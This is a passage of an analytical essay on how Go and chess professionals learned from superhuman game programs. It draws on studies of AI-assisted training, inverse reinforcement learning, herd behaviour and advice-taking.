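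Players took ideas from the records. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) describes the gasp in the commentary room on 23 May, when Ke Jie opened his match against AlphaGo with an early move on a 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges of a corner. Professionals normally saved that move for later in the game, and AlphaGo was the only player known to use it as an opening gambit. Ke had no access to AlphaGo's evaluations, but he could see that it kept playing there. Cerioli and colleagues also cite research showing that professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then settled down. These observations show that an idea can spread through a profession before anyone can ask the AI about it, but not that the players who adopted these moves were playing better.

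In the trend that Choi and colleagues fitted to their data, the gain over the very slow improvement already under way was about 0.15 points in the second quarter of 2017, 0.39 in the last quarter, when Leela Zero appeared, and 1.31 at the end of 2019. About 70 per cent of the gain came after Leela Zero's release, whichever study has the better starting date. Extended backwards, the line meets the old trend around January 2017, which is as consistent with AlphaGo's online games as with Leela. That date deserves little weight, because the fitted line is straight and the real improvement may have started slowly.

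Continued study with better and better programs is a more natural explanation for such a long improvement than AlphaGo's games are. The games could explain it only if players needed nearly three years to work out what they could learn from them, which is possible. Even if continued study is the explanation, we still don't know which part of it helped.

### Feedback on mistakes

In a 2021 interview quoted by Choi and colleagues, Shin Jin-seo said that reviewing games with other players had become "almost meaningless", because a program gives the win rate after each move. He called a fall from 60 to 40 per cent an error and a fall from 80 to 20 a critical mistake.

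This kind of feedback requires a score but no predicted sequences of moves. If it produced most of the improvement in human play, then access to the AI's win rates helped players more than access to its predicted sequences.

Choi and colleagues found that after February 2017, the number of opening moves that lost at least 10 points fell by 33.7 per cent, and the largest drop in each player's opening shrank by 21.9 per cent. They conclude that players improved mainly by reducing the number and size of their large mistakes, but the sizes of these changes don't support that. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so a gain of 0.756 points per move adds up to about 11 points. The largest drop averaged less than 6 points over the whole period, so shrinking it by about a fifth accounts for only 1 to 1.5 of those points. The other 10 or so must come from small improvements spread over many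 moves.

Feedback may still be responsible for those small improvements. Colleagues reviewing a game could find the blunder that lost it, but they couldn't know that a natural-looking move on the ninth turn had lowered the chance of winning by two percentage points. A program shows such losses immediately. It also shows which move would have avoided them, so the data don't distinguish the effect of learning that a move was bad from the effect of seeing a better one.

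### Practice against a machine

The best evidence that people can improve by playing against a computer comes from chess. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka followed more than 50,000 players through 1.6 million tournament games between 1970 and 2000. Commercial chess computers reached Western Europe from 1977, and Western players improved after that. The computers spread in the Soviet Union only after 1989, and Soviet players then partly caught up.

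Several details suggest that the computers caused the improvement. Because of a technical limitation, early machines made better opponents for someone playing White, and players' results improved more with White than with Black. Only players weaker than the machines of their day benefited. Players with few chess events nearby gained most, which suggests that the computer was replacing human opponents they couldn't find. But it was an imperfect replacement, because machines don't blunder from fatigue, and players who had access to them became worse at punishing human blunders.

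These results cast some doubt on the view that people need to see an AI's reasoning. As Choi and colleagues point out, an early chess computer gave its user only a move. But it responded to whatever the user played, so someone who wondered whether an attack would work could try it, lose, and then try a different version. People watching AlphaGo play Lee Sedol saw only its responses to his moves. Being able to choose the position may matter as much as seeing the AI's score for it.

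Choi and colleagues tried to rule out practice as the explanation in Go by looking for an improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an earlier and much weaker program. They found none. But Crazy Stone's rating was just under 2,000, while the best professionals were rated about 3,800. If the lesson from chess holds, professionals should have gained nothing from so weak an opponent, so the practice explanation also predicts no improvement. Professionals of every level improved later, but that doesn't count against practice either, because by then all of them were weaker than the programs.

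The stage of the game at which players improved is stronger evidence. Practice games continue long after the opening, but the improvement was concentrated in the early moves. In Choi and colleagues' data, younger players' extra gain averages 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and only 0.050 over the first 180. That leaves roughly 0.02 points per move after move 30, a tenth of the earlier rate. Practice therefore fits poorly as the main cause of better openings, though it may have helped in other ways. According to Lantz, in *Go Lives*, many professionals play against KataGo on their own, and Fanatical Futurist credits wider access to AI training with helping more women to climb the rankings.

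### More examples or better questions?

In a note to his essay, Karlsson challenges Shin and colleagues' explanation. He observes that Lizzie users on online forums don't seem to study its reasoning much, and instead look for the moves where the win rate suddenly falls. He suspects that open-source programs helped by letting players see so many examples of AI play that they came to recognise good moves without needing reasons.

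On this view, reasons may even have held players back. Human principles are simplifications that people can apply in their heads, while a program judges each position by the specific sequences that could follow. Karlsson compares this with young chess grandmasters who, he says, became strong by playing fast online games for ten or more hours a day. One reader asked for a source, because the titled players he had heard from all recommended slow games.

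A strong amateur Go player replied that forum users are mostly beginners and casual players. Professionals such as Michael Redmond, who analyses games in online broadcasts, explore variations in depth. The amateur also explained that a single move is hard to learn from because a small change in the surrounding stones can make it wrong, and the move itself doesn't show which stones matter.

Suppose the program recommends move X, and the player thinks the opponent could refute it with Y. In the program's variation, the opponent instead concedes something and takes compensation elsewhere. The player enters X and Y anyway and sees from the program's continuation that Y fails because of one particular stone, so the player knows to look for that stone before playing X in another game. An AlphaGo game record would have shown X, perhaps followed by the concession, but not why Y fails.

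Such a counterfactual query gives access to the AI's reasoning in the sense Shin and colleagues intended. It is also compatible with much of what Karlsson says. He describes players as learning by recognising patterns rather than applying principles, and a player can train that recognition on the answers to well-chosen questions.

There is still disagreement about whether players need to be able to question the AI. By the summer of 2017, they had roughly 120 AlphaGo games to study. Someone with a public program could produce more games than that at home and could also question the program about them. Because public programs gave players both, none of these studies can separate the effect of having more examples from the effect of being able to ask questions.

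An experiment could separate the effect of seeing an AI's games from the effect of being able to question the program. Researchers could give three groups of strong Go players the same AI games, one group with only the game records, one with win rates added and one with the program itself, and test everyone later without help. The test should include familiar positions altered by moving a single stone so that the best reply changes. If seeing the games is enough, the groups should do about equally well. If questioning the program matters, the group that had it should do better, especially on the altered positions.

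The reply to Karlsson seems right about how strong players use these programs, and it explains why players learn little from seeing only a move. But it doesn't show that questioning the programs produced most of the measured gain, which occurred in the part of the game where memorised patterns are most useful.

### What professionals still don't get from the programs

Professionals value the programs highly. The Korean news report *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) quotes Lee Sedol as saying that Go has shown how quickly people improve as they understand and learn from AI. He compared the gap between his own strength and Shin Jin-seo's to that between heaven and earth.

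Professional Go players are less confident that they understand what they have learned from AI. The journalist Michelle Kim wrote about their training in a 2026 MIT Technology Review article, *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*. In passages quoted by towforce (2026) in *Article*, a chess forum post, she reports that even top players, including Shin Jin-seo, don't understand all of the AI's moves. One professional told her that "it seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension". Lee, who learned Go as an art, objected that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art.

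Shin Jin-seo has probably studied with these programs as intensively as anyone. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese news report on his handicap match against KataGo, says he spends more than ten hours a day with AI and that 37.5 per cent of his moves match its recommendations, against an average of 28.5 per cent. In the first game, KataGo played an unusual third move. Shin said afterwards that everything he had prepared was useless within two moves, and that he had felt like asking to start again. He made no clear mistake in the opening, but his advantage slowly shrank, and he lost after a slight error at move 90.

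## Why is an AI's decision easy to misread?

An AI's decision shows which option it preferred, but not by how much or why. KataGo's third move surprised Shin Jin-seo even though he had queried Go programs for years. Professionals who had only AlphaGo's game records in 2016 had less help than he did in understanding the AI's moves.

A game record shows which move the AI chose, but not how much better it was than the alternatives. That difference matters to a player deciding what to study. If the AI's move gives it a 54 per cent chance of winning and the next best gives it 53.9 per cent, the player loses almost nothing by failing to understand the choice. If the next best gives it 41 per cent, the move may be the most instructive one in the game. Win rates for the alternatives would distinguish the two cases, but they wouldn't explain why the AI's move was better, which is harder to work out.

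### Two accounts of one move

Suppose a Go AI playing Black cuts between two white stones on the left side, and a professional can think of two possible reasons. The first is that the cut leaves Black's stones in a flexible formation that is good in most positions. The second is that the cut works only because of a black stone in the far corner. Without that stone, White could capture the cutting stone in a ladder, a chase in which the fleeing stones zigzag across the board, under threat of capture at every step. The corner stone lies in their path and lets them escape.

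The explanations imply different moves in the next game. A player who wrongly accepts the explanation based on shape will make the same cut even when there is no stone in the corner, and will lose the chase.

Say that the AI had a 0.9 chance of making this cut if the shape account is true, and also 0.9 if the stone account is true. Bayes' rule gives the effect of an observation on the odds between them:

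odds afterwards = odds before × P(observation | stone account) / P(observation | shape account).

Seeing the cut multiplies the odds between the accounts by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so a professional who thought them equally likely beforehand should still think so afterwards. Replaying the game a hundred times doesn't change the odds either.

The professional now takes the corner stone off the board and runs the program again. If only the shape matters, the program should still cut, and the chance of a different move is perhaps 0.1. If the stone matters, that chance is 0.9. Seeing the move change therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or nine to one in favour of the stone account. Had the program cut anyway, the odds would have favoured the shape account by the same ratio.

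Game records contain some of these experiments by accident. In another game the AI may face a similar position without the corner stone and play elsewhere. But many other stones will differ too, so the chance of a different move might be 0.6 on the shape account and 0.95 on the stone account. Seeing the AI play elsewhere would then shift the odds by only about 1.6 to one. The professional would need five such games, all with the same result, to learn as much as from one counterfactual query. So Karlsson could be right that players learn a good deal from a large supply of AI games, even if his critic is right that they would learn it much faster by asking questions.

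A query tests only the explanations that the player has thought of, so someone who never suspects that the corner stone matters won't try removing it. Removing a stone also changes the balance of the whole game, so the program may switch moves for an unrelated reason.

### What behaviour reveals about goals and beliefs

Computer scientists study a general version of this problem. In reinforcement learning, a designer assigns a number, called a reward, to each situation, and a program learns behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and tries to recover the rewards. Ng and Russell set out this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that many different ways of assigning rewards can make the same behaviour optimal.

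Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the central result. Observed behaviour π is optimal for a list of rewards R exactly when, for every available action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)·V ≥ 0, where V = R + γ·P_π·V.

V is the total reward the agent can expect from each situation if it keeps behaving as observed, with later rewards discounted by the factor γ. P_π and P_a give the probabilities of what happens next under the observed behaviour and under action *a*. The inequality means that the agent would never gain by taking *a* once and then returning to its observed behaviour. So each choice rules out only the rewards that would have made another action better. A reward of zero everywhere is never ruled out, because it makes all actions equally good.

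Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh point out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations produce the same behaviour as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 in any environment, just as it makes no difference whether a shop counts its profits in dollars or cents. Ambiguity is harmful when two rewards lead to the same decisions in the situations observed but different decisions elsewhere. A Go program built to maximise its chance of winning and one built to maximise its winning margin will often choose the same moves in a close game. Once well ahead, the first will give up points to make the win safer, while the second will keep trying to gain more. AlphaGo's value network estimated only the chance of winning, so a spectator who thought the program was maximising its margin would have mistaken its safe moves for weak ones.

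Even infinite data of the same kind typically leave several rewards consistent with the behaviour, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that when an expert acts in one fixed environment, an observer can't distinguish the true reward from one that adds a bonus for entering certain situations and takes it back when the expert leaves them. The observer therefore can't tell whether the expert values a situation for itself or for what it leads to. Similarly, a student of Go who sees an AI build a wall of stones facing the centre can't tell whether it did so because walls are generally useful or because this one made a particular attack possible forty moves later.

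Changing the environment, as in taking the stone off the board, does help. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose how the environment responds to the agent's actions needs only a few experiments to remove all but the harmless ambiguity. Under somewhat different assumptions, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two sufficiently different environments are typically enough.

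Methods that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour assume we know how well the agent pursues those goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. Any reward then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. An agent that always plays X may want X and be good at getting it. It may hate X and reliably do the opposite of what it wants. Or it may want nothing and play X out of habit. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these implausible pairs of reward and planner take fewer words to describe than a realistic account of someone's goals and weaknesses. Watching the agent in more environments need not help either, since a planner that works against the reward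 in one environment may do so in all of them.

In Go this last difficulty is mild. DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win, and its results left little doubt that it was good at it. What remained unknown was what it believed about each position, and beliefs are also hard to recover from behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show this with an imaginary medical AI that chooses between two treatments. They assume that its goal is known and that it predicts the results of both treatments perfectly for ordinary patients. They then construct two models of the disease that it might be using. The chances of a good outcome under each model follow from their equations:

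| Patients | Model the AI might be using | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Either | 40% | 60% |
| Also taking a drug that fixes blood pressure | First | 20% | 80% |
| Also taking a drug that fixes blood pressure | Second | 80% | 40% |

The AI prescribes treatment 1 to ordinary patients under either model. When patients also take the blood-pressure drug, it still prescribes treatment 1 under the first model but prescribes treatment 0 under the second. Watching it treat ordinary patients can't show which it will prescribe to patients on the drug. Bellot and colleagues also show that observers can sometimes rule out some decisions, and that this is more likely when the new condition was already common among the cases they watched. Similarly, someone studying AlphaGo's games should be able to predict its play best in positions like those in the records.

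### Seeing choices without the evidence behind them

Economists studied a related problem when they asked why people follow crowds. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows that when people decide one after another and can see the earlier decisions, they end up doing what others do and neglecting their own information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published a similar model the same year.

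Suppose visitors choose in turn between restaurants A and B, each with a private tip that is right 70 per cent of the time. The first two visitors have tips for A and go there. The third has a tip for B but can work out that the first two tips favoured A, so she goes to A too. The fourth learns nothing from the third visitor's choice, because the third would have chosen A whatever her tip. From then on everyone picks A. The hundredth visitor sees 99 matching choices that rest on only two tips. When the first two tips agree, both are wrong about 16 per cent of the time. Economists call this an information cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) write in a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that cascades can block learning completely.

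If each visitor instead posted how confident they were that A is better, the third visitor would post 70 per cent if her tip favoured B and 93 per cent if it favoured A. She would eat at A either way, but everyone behind her could work out her tip from the number, and learning would continue. A win rate does the same for a Go move, because it shows differences in strength that the choice of move hides.

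The economic models suggest how AlphaGo's ideas could seem better understood than they were. Once fifty professionals have adopted an AlphaGo opening, the next one may count fifty separate expert endorsements, even though all fifty rely on the program's judgement. The models are not a reason to ignore AlphaGo, since copying a program that beats everyone is more sensible than following a stranger into a restaurant.

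### How move 37 looked at the time

People understand each other despite this ambiguity because they make strong assumptions about how others choose their actions. The psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that we explain an action by assuming the person is taking sensible steps towards a goal, then inferring which goal and beliefs would make those steps sensible. This is inverse reinforcement learning in which the observer's assumptions about the planner come from experience of other people. It works well for people but may fail for an AI that plans differently.

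Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol shocked players so much that they wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects the memories of two DeepMind researchers who watched it. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalls that players learn from a young age to play it only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth.

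Marc Lanctot, who had helped build AlphaGo, was watching in DeepMind's London office as his colleague Lucas Baker explained the games. Baker knew both Go and the technology behind AlphaGo, but the move surprised him, and he tried to work out aloud why the program had chosen it. Lanctot remembers people in the room spending the next hour or two discussing what the program's plan might be. They knew how the program worked in general, but they couldn't tell from that what this move was for.

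Suspecting a mistake was reasonable, because the rule about the third and fourth lines sums up long experience of human play, and a person who breaks such a rule is usually wrong. The spectators assumed that AlphaGo planned its moves like every strong player they had met. When the stone later proved useful, they could drop the idea of a mistake, but they still had to guess which features of the position had made the fifth line right. Both accounts come from people who worked on AlphaGo and spoke about the move years later, so they are better evidence of the general confusion than of exactly what anyone thought.

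People who expect an AI to play like a strong human are often right, which makes the exceptions hard to spot. Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, rediscovered the corner sequences that humans use and then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Someone who interpreted its moves as a strong human's would therefore have been about right for much of a game.

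Poker players had a similar experience in 2017 with Libratus, a program that often bet many times the amount already in the pot. According to Noam Brown, who led its development, top players had neglected such overbets because they associated them with bad players. At the end of each day, his team gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held, including cards that opponents normally never see. The professionals still lost, but they left saying they would overbet more, and the tactic has since become popular in high-stakes games. By Brown's account, though, overbets only work in the right situations and with the right balance of strong and weak hands, and that is much harder to learn from a log than the idea of betting big.

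### People expect an AI to find hard what they find hard

A few experiments have measured how people interpret an AI's performance. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to people recruited online and to ChatGPT 3.5. The people got 67 per cent right on average, and ChatGPT got 82 per cent. ChatGPT failed about as often on problems that nearly everyone solved as on problems that most people got wrong.

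The researchers then paid 911 other participants to predict which problems ChatGPT would solve. Their average forecast, an 80 per cent success rate, was almost exactly right, but they were poor at predicting which problems it would get right. They expected it to succeed about 90 per cent of the time on the problems easiest for humans and about 65 per cent on the hardest. For each ten-point increase in the percentage of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their forecast for ChatGPT by about three percentage points, roughly half as much as another group lowered theirs for a human.

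Participants also drew the wrong lessons from examples. They lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one. This is a sensible way to judge a student, but for ChatGPT, failing at simple subtraction was no worse a sign than failing at algebra.

Experience corrected the error only partly. In a further experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or to the AI, and saw after each whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were easy and half were hard. Humans succeeded on 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66 per cent of each. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which would solve 72 per cent of the problems, against 66 per cent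 for giving everything to the AI.

The researchers gave the AI a name and made its answers appear as if typed for 59 participants, and presented it as an anonymous black box to 58 others. Afterwards, 34 per cent of the first group gave the AI all the work, compared with 15 per cent of the black-box group. In the first group, 55 per cent split the work correctly, compared with 73 per cent in the black-box group. People seem to have learned more from the same kind of record when nothing encouraged them to imagine a person behind it. The groups were small, and the difference in correct choices is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

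Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar pattern outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real answers that other parents had rated as equally useless. Some answers misunderstood the question in a way a person might. For example, a parent who asked which car seat to buy might be told where in the car to put it. Others were further off, as if the same parent were told about baby food. Trust fell 75 per cent more after the less human errors, and 39 per cent of the parents who saw them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the more human ones. Later use of the chatbot was also lower, at 1.3 per cent compared with 3.3 per cent, but those shares are only about six and fifteen people.

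Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about a much wider range of questions, drawn from 79 tasks, from law to logic puzzles. For each judgement, a participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. In a statistical model fitted to the judgements, the estimated chance of a revision was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

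When people did generalise from one of the language model's answers, their predictions about its other answers were often wrong. For example, Meta's Llama-2 correctly worked out which footballer ended up in which position after some team-mates had swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a second puzzle worded in almost the same way, but it got that one wrong.

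Vafa and colleagues conclude from such cases that a model that answers more questions correctly can be worse in practice if people misjudge where it will succeed. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. Users of the first soon learn to use it only for arithmetic and get correct answers every time. Users of the second see it solve advanced problems, trust it with all three subjects, and get a wrong answer a third of the time if they ask about each equally often.

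Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. They scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the answers. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, when right and wrong answers counted equally, but last when wrong answers counted so heavily that a user would need 99 per cent confidence before relying on the model. I would not put much weight on that last order, because the scores ran only from 0.379 to 0.392 and were based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated expectations, not on people using the models.

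Whether people generalise too much or too little seems to depend on what they are comparing. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Vafa and colleagues found that people did not generalise at all between most pairs of questions. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalise between subjects they see as related, such as mathematics and physics, but not from mathematics to literature.

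ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama-2 are long out of date, and current models would solve nearly all of those school problems. The findings about people may hold true longer than the findings about the models, but they apply to Go only by analogy. The participants were predicting when an AI would be right, while a professional studying AlphaGo already assumed it was right and wanted to know why.

### Advice without reasons

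Someone can also read an AI's decision correctly and then give it too little weight. Psychologists measure this by asking for an estimate, showing the person an adviser's estimate, and asking again:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × advice.

If a player puts their winning chances at 60 per cent, the program's estimate is 40, and the player settles on 54, then *w* is 0.3. Yaniv and Kleinberger argued in 2000 that people set *w* too low because they know the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's. If they are right, people who see only an AI's actions would discount its choices even when they know it is better than they are.

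Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, tested how far skilled people follow answers given without reasons. They asked 102 tournament chess players in Lebanon to judge which side was better in a series of positions, and by how much, choosing from four options. The players then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. One answer, picked at random, earned ten dollars if it was correct.

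The better of two advisers was an International Master, rated above every participant, who got 75 per cent of the positions right. His advice raised the stronger half of the players from 41.2 to 50.8 per cent correct and the weaker half from 32.9 to 42.5. If players had followed his advice whenever it was likely to be better than their own judgement, the stronger half would have gained another 22 percentage points and the weaker half another 30, bringing both to about 73 per cent. Even players who knew his rating kept their own answer about half the time when they disagreed with him.

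That hurt the players' results. If their mistakes were unrelated to the adviser's, then when exactly one of the two was right, the adviser was right about four times as often as a stronger player and six times as often as a weaker one. A player who couldn't check the adviser's reasons should nearly always have switched.

The experiment doesn't show that missing reasons caused the reluctance, because no group received the adviser's reasons. The players had also committed to an answer beforehand, which may have made them less willing to change it. Bouacida and colleagues suggest overconfidence or a wish to stay in control as other possible causes, although a questionnaire measuring that wish did not predict who kept their answers. Finally, the adviser was human, and the researchers note that chess players treat computer analysis as the gold standard, so the players might well have followed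 a program more readily.

### Misreading, ignoring and discounting

Experts who watch a superior AI and then decide no better than before may have made different mistakes, and what helps correct one may be useless for another.

| What happened | In Go | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading: the player has the wrong reason for the AI's move | Copying the cut without the corner stone | Queries that separate the possible reasons |
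| Ignoring: the player dismisses the move or sees no use for it | Treating move 37 as a slip | Showing what the player's own habits cost |
| Discounting: the player takes in the AI's judgement but gives it too little weight | Moving from 60 to 54 per cent when the program says 40 | A record of who was right when the two disagreed |

If a player has misread a move, evidence that the AI is usually right would make them copy it more confidently in the wrong positions. Showing variations won't help someone who never opens them. An explanation may lead someone who discounts the AI to trust it more, but it can also make people confident when they shouldn't be.

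Public Go programs could help with all three problems, because players could change the position, see how much their own moves hurt their chances and try to refute a suggestion. This may be partly why the programs worked better than AlphaGo's game records. But because they could help with all three, the improvement after 2017 doesn't show which problem had been holding players back, and nobody measured misreading directly.

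Sometimes an expert understands an AI's choice, believes it is good, and still doesn't copy it. Dharna and colleagues report such a case from Diplomacy, a board game about rival European powers. In a version where players can't talk to each other, Meta's program Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally a land power, as a naval one. This left Germany's western border open to France, but most French players didn't attack because they thought a German fleet was no threat. Markus Zijlstra, an expert who played against the program, saw what it was doing and adopted some of its other ideas. He suspects the German opening would improve his average results too, but he won't play it in full because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in.

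## Can people gain from copying an AI without understanding it?

Many people adopt an AI's choice before they can say why it works, whereas Markus Zijlstra understood Diplodocus's German opening and still wouldn't play it. Copying a better decision helps on that occasion, but the person may have to make later decisions without the AI. Even then, people can gain from having copied an AI's actions, provided that what they copy is simple and visibly pays off.

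### What chess players took from AlphaZero

Apart from Go, chess is the best-known case of experts learning from an AI's games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, decisively beat Stockfish, the strongest program then available, in a 100-game match. DeepMind published ten of the games in December 2017 and another 200 games a year later. Nielsen, who led Magnus Carlsen's team of analysts when Carlsen was world champion, recalls in *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019) that players had little else to learn from at first. DeepMind's first paper showed which opening moves AlphaZero preferred but not why, so players had to interpret the games themselves.

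AlphaZero gave up pawns and even pieces for attacking chances that might pay off only much later. It also often advanced a pawn on the edge of the board until it stood next to the enemy king's shelter and took away squares the king might need. During 2019 Carlsen began doing the same. In June he said he had become "a very different player in terms of style", and credited AlphaZero and the grandmaster Daniil Dubov.

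Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta argue that AlphaZero caused such changes. They treat the program's arrival as an outside shock, meaning that it changed what players could learn but didn't depend on how any of them was playing. In their paper's abstract, which the economist Tyler Cowen reprints in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas*, they conclude that at least Carlsen, the highest-rated player in chess history, learned and adopted new ideas from the program, and that other players may have too. One player is limited evidence for a claim about experts. DeepMind also released the games to everyone at once, so the date alone can't separate AlphaZero's influence from Dubov's.

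Cowen accepts that AlphaZero produced some new ideas, including the advance of the rook's pawn, but thinks they explain very little of the recent improvement in chess. He gives more weight to the internet, which finds more talented players and lets them play more, and even to ordinary endgame study. He also doubts that AlphaZero had much to do with Carlsen's results in 2019, when Carlsen didn't lose a game. Carlsen has lost since, and his opponents, who could study the same games, haven't overwhelmed him with surprises from AlphaZero. Cowen measured none of this, but the examples in Nielsen's article fit a modest effect. In June 2019, Carlsen pushed his rook's pawn against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov and reached a position that Nielsen considers strategically won, but Mamedyarov drew the game. Two months earlier, Mamedyarov could have tried a similar advance against Carlsen but chose a traditional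 plan. Neither the live commentary nor the press conference mentioned the alternative, although players had been able to study AlphaZero's first ten games for sixteen months.

They also had more than game records to learn from. In January 2019 Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan published *Game Changer*, which drew on access to AlphaZero's developers and many unpublished games. Sadler and Regan formed hypotheses about why the program played as it did, and the developers helped confirm or refute them. One chapter is about the rook's pawn. DeepMind's 2017 paper had named the opening that Carlsen used against Mamedyarov but gave only its first few moves. The game that showed how to continue came from tests run for the book. Sadler and Regan also noticed that AlphaZero tended to give its king more free squares than other programs did, which helps explain some of Carlsen's stranger king placements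 that year.

Public programs arrived at about the same time. Doknjas (2022) reports in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* that the open-source Leela Chess Zero followed AlphaZero's approach from 2018. He notes that advancing the rook's pawn was an old idea that the new programs rated more highly. One sharp way of using it became popular from 2019, just as leading players began to use these programs widely. Chess therefore has the same problem as Go, because the ideas clearly spread from AI to people, but mostly after players could read explanations of them and query similar programs.

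### Showing the best move or only the critical moment

INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues with about 300 chess players, 36 of them with official master titles, from 55 countries. Everyone played full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it marked the same moments as important without suggesting a move (an "attention signal"). In the rest, players had no help.

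Action signals improved the marked decision most, but players made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the moves that followed. Attention signals improved the marked decision less but led to stronger play afterwards. Expert players got over 70 per cent of the benefit of action signals from attention signals, while weaker players gained less from them and often needed to see the move. Players did better with either signal than with none, so copying helped overall despite the later mistakes and slower decisions.

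One participant admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Laziness may be only part of the explanation. A player who finds a strong move has usually worked out some of what comes next, while a player who is given the move reaches the same position without that preparation. An attention signal doesn't give reasons either, but it shows players where it is likely to be worth looking for their own.

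These results concern moves later in the same game. Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani then studied learning over 12 weeks, with 216 members of chess clubs. All the students trained on the same platform, which alerted them at critical moments. After they moved, it either confirmed their choice or showed the better move and explained it. Half of them also had a button that revealed the best move before they chose. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students without the button improved by 64 per cent, and students with it by 30 per cent. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the difference remained weeks after the training.

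According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the button displayed a move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. So the students who could see more of the AI's reasoning learned less. Both groups got explanations, but the students without the button got them only after their own attempt. If the results carry over to Go, they suggest that professionals gained from Leela Zero partly because they usually consulted it after a game, when they had already chosen their moves.

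Students with the button asked for about five moves per game in the first week and eleven in the last, even though they knew it was bad for them. They also played 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said that using the button made success feel less like their own. If learning rises in proportion to the number of games, playing fewer games would have cut the gain from 64 to about 49 per cent, which explains less than half of the shortfall. Most of the rest presumably came from thinking less during the games they played. The button reduced learning less for students who had reported spending more hours a week on chess beforehand, but it reduced learning as much for stronger players as for weaker ones.

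Asking for help harmed learning in positions that were hard for the student but within reach, and made little difference in positions that were trivial or far too difficult. The students chose when to ask, so the evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence from comparing the groups. The pattern makes sense, though, because someone who couldn't have found a move anyway misses little useful practice by copying it.

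The button also didn't leave students worse off than if they'd had no training. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, notes that both groups improved more than club members who hadn't taken part, although people who volunteer for 12 weeks of training may be keener to begin with. But in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), one group solving fraction problems could ask ChatGPT for hints or complete solutions to some of them, while the other worked alone with a page of tips. The people who had used ChatGPT did worse by themselves afterwards and gave up sooner. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some may have seen no reason to start working once the help disappeared.

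### When the best move is a bad one to copy

The best move for a perfect player can be a poor choice for someone who doesn't know how to continue. Suppose a chess program recommends a sharp attack. If the player finds the one correct follow-up, they win 80 per cent of the time. If they miss it, they win only 30 per cent. With a probability *p* of finding it, their chance of winning is

80*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 + 50*p* per cent.

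A quieter move would give a perfect player 60 per cent and this player 55, a small drop because mistakes do less harm there. The attack is better for this player only if *p* is above 0.5. At *p* = 0.3 it gives them 45 per cent, ten points less than the quiet move. Seeing a variation that contains the follow-up might raise *p* to 0.9, in which case the attack would give them 75 per cent. The AI's expected continuation can therefore help a player a lot even if they have no interest in why the attack works.

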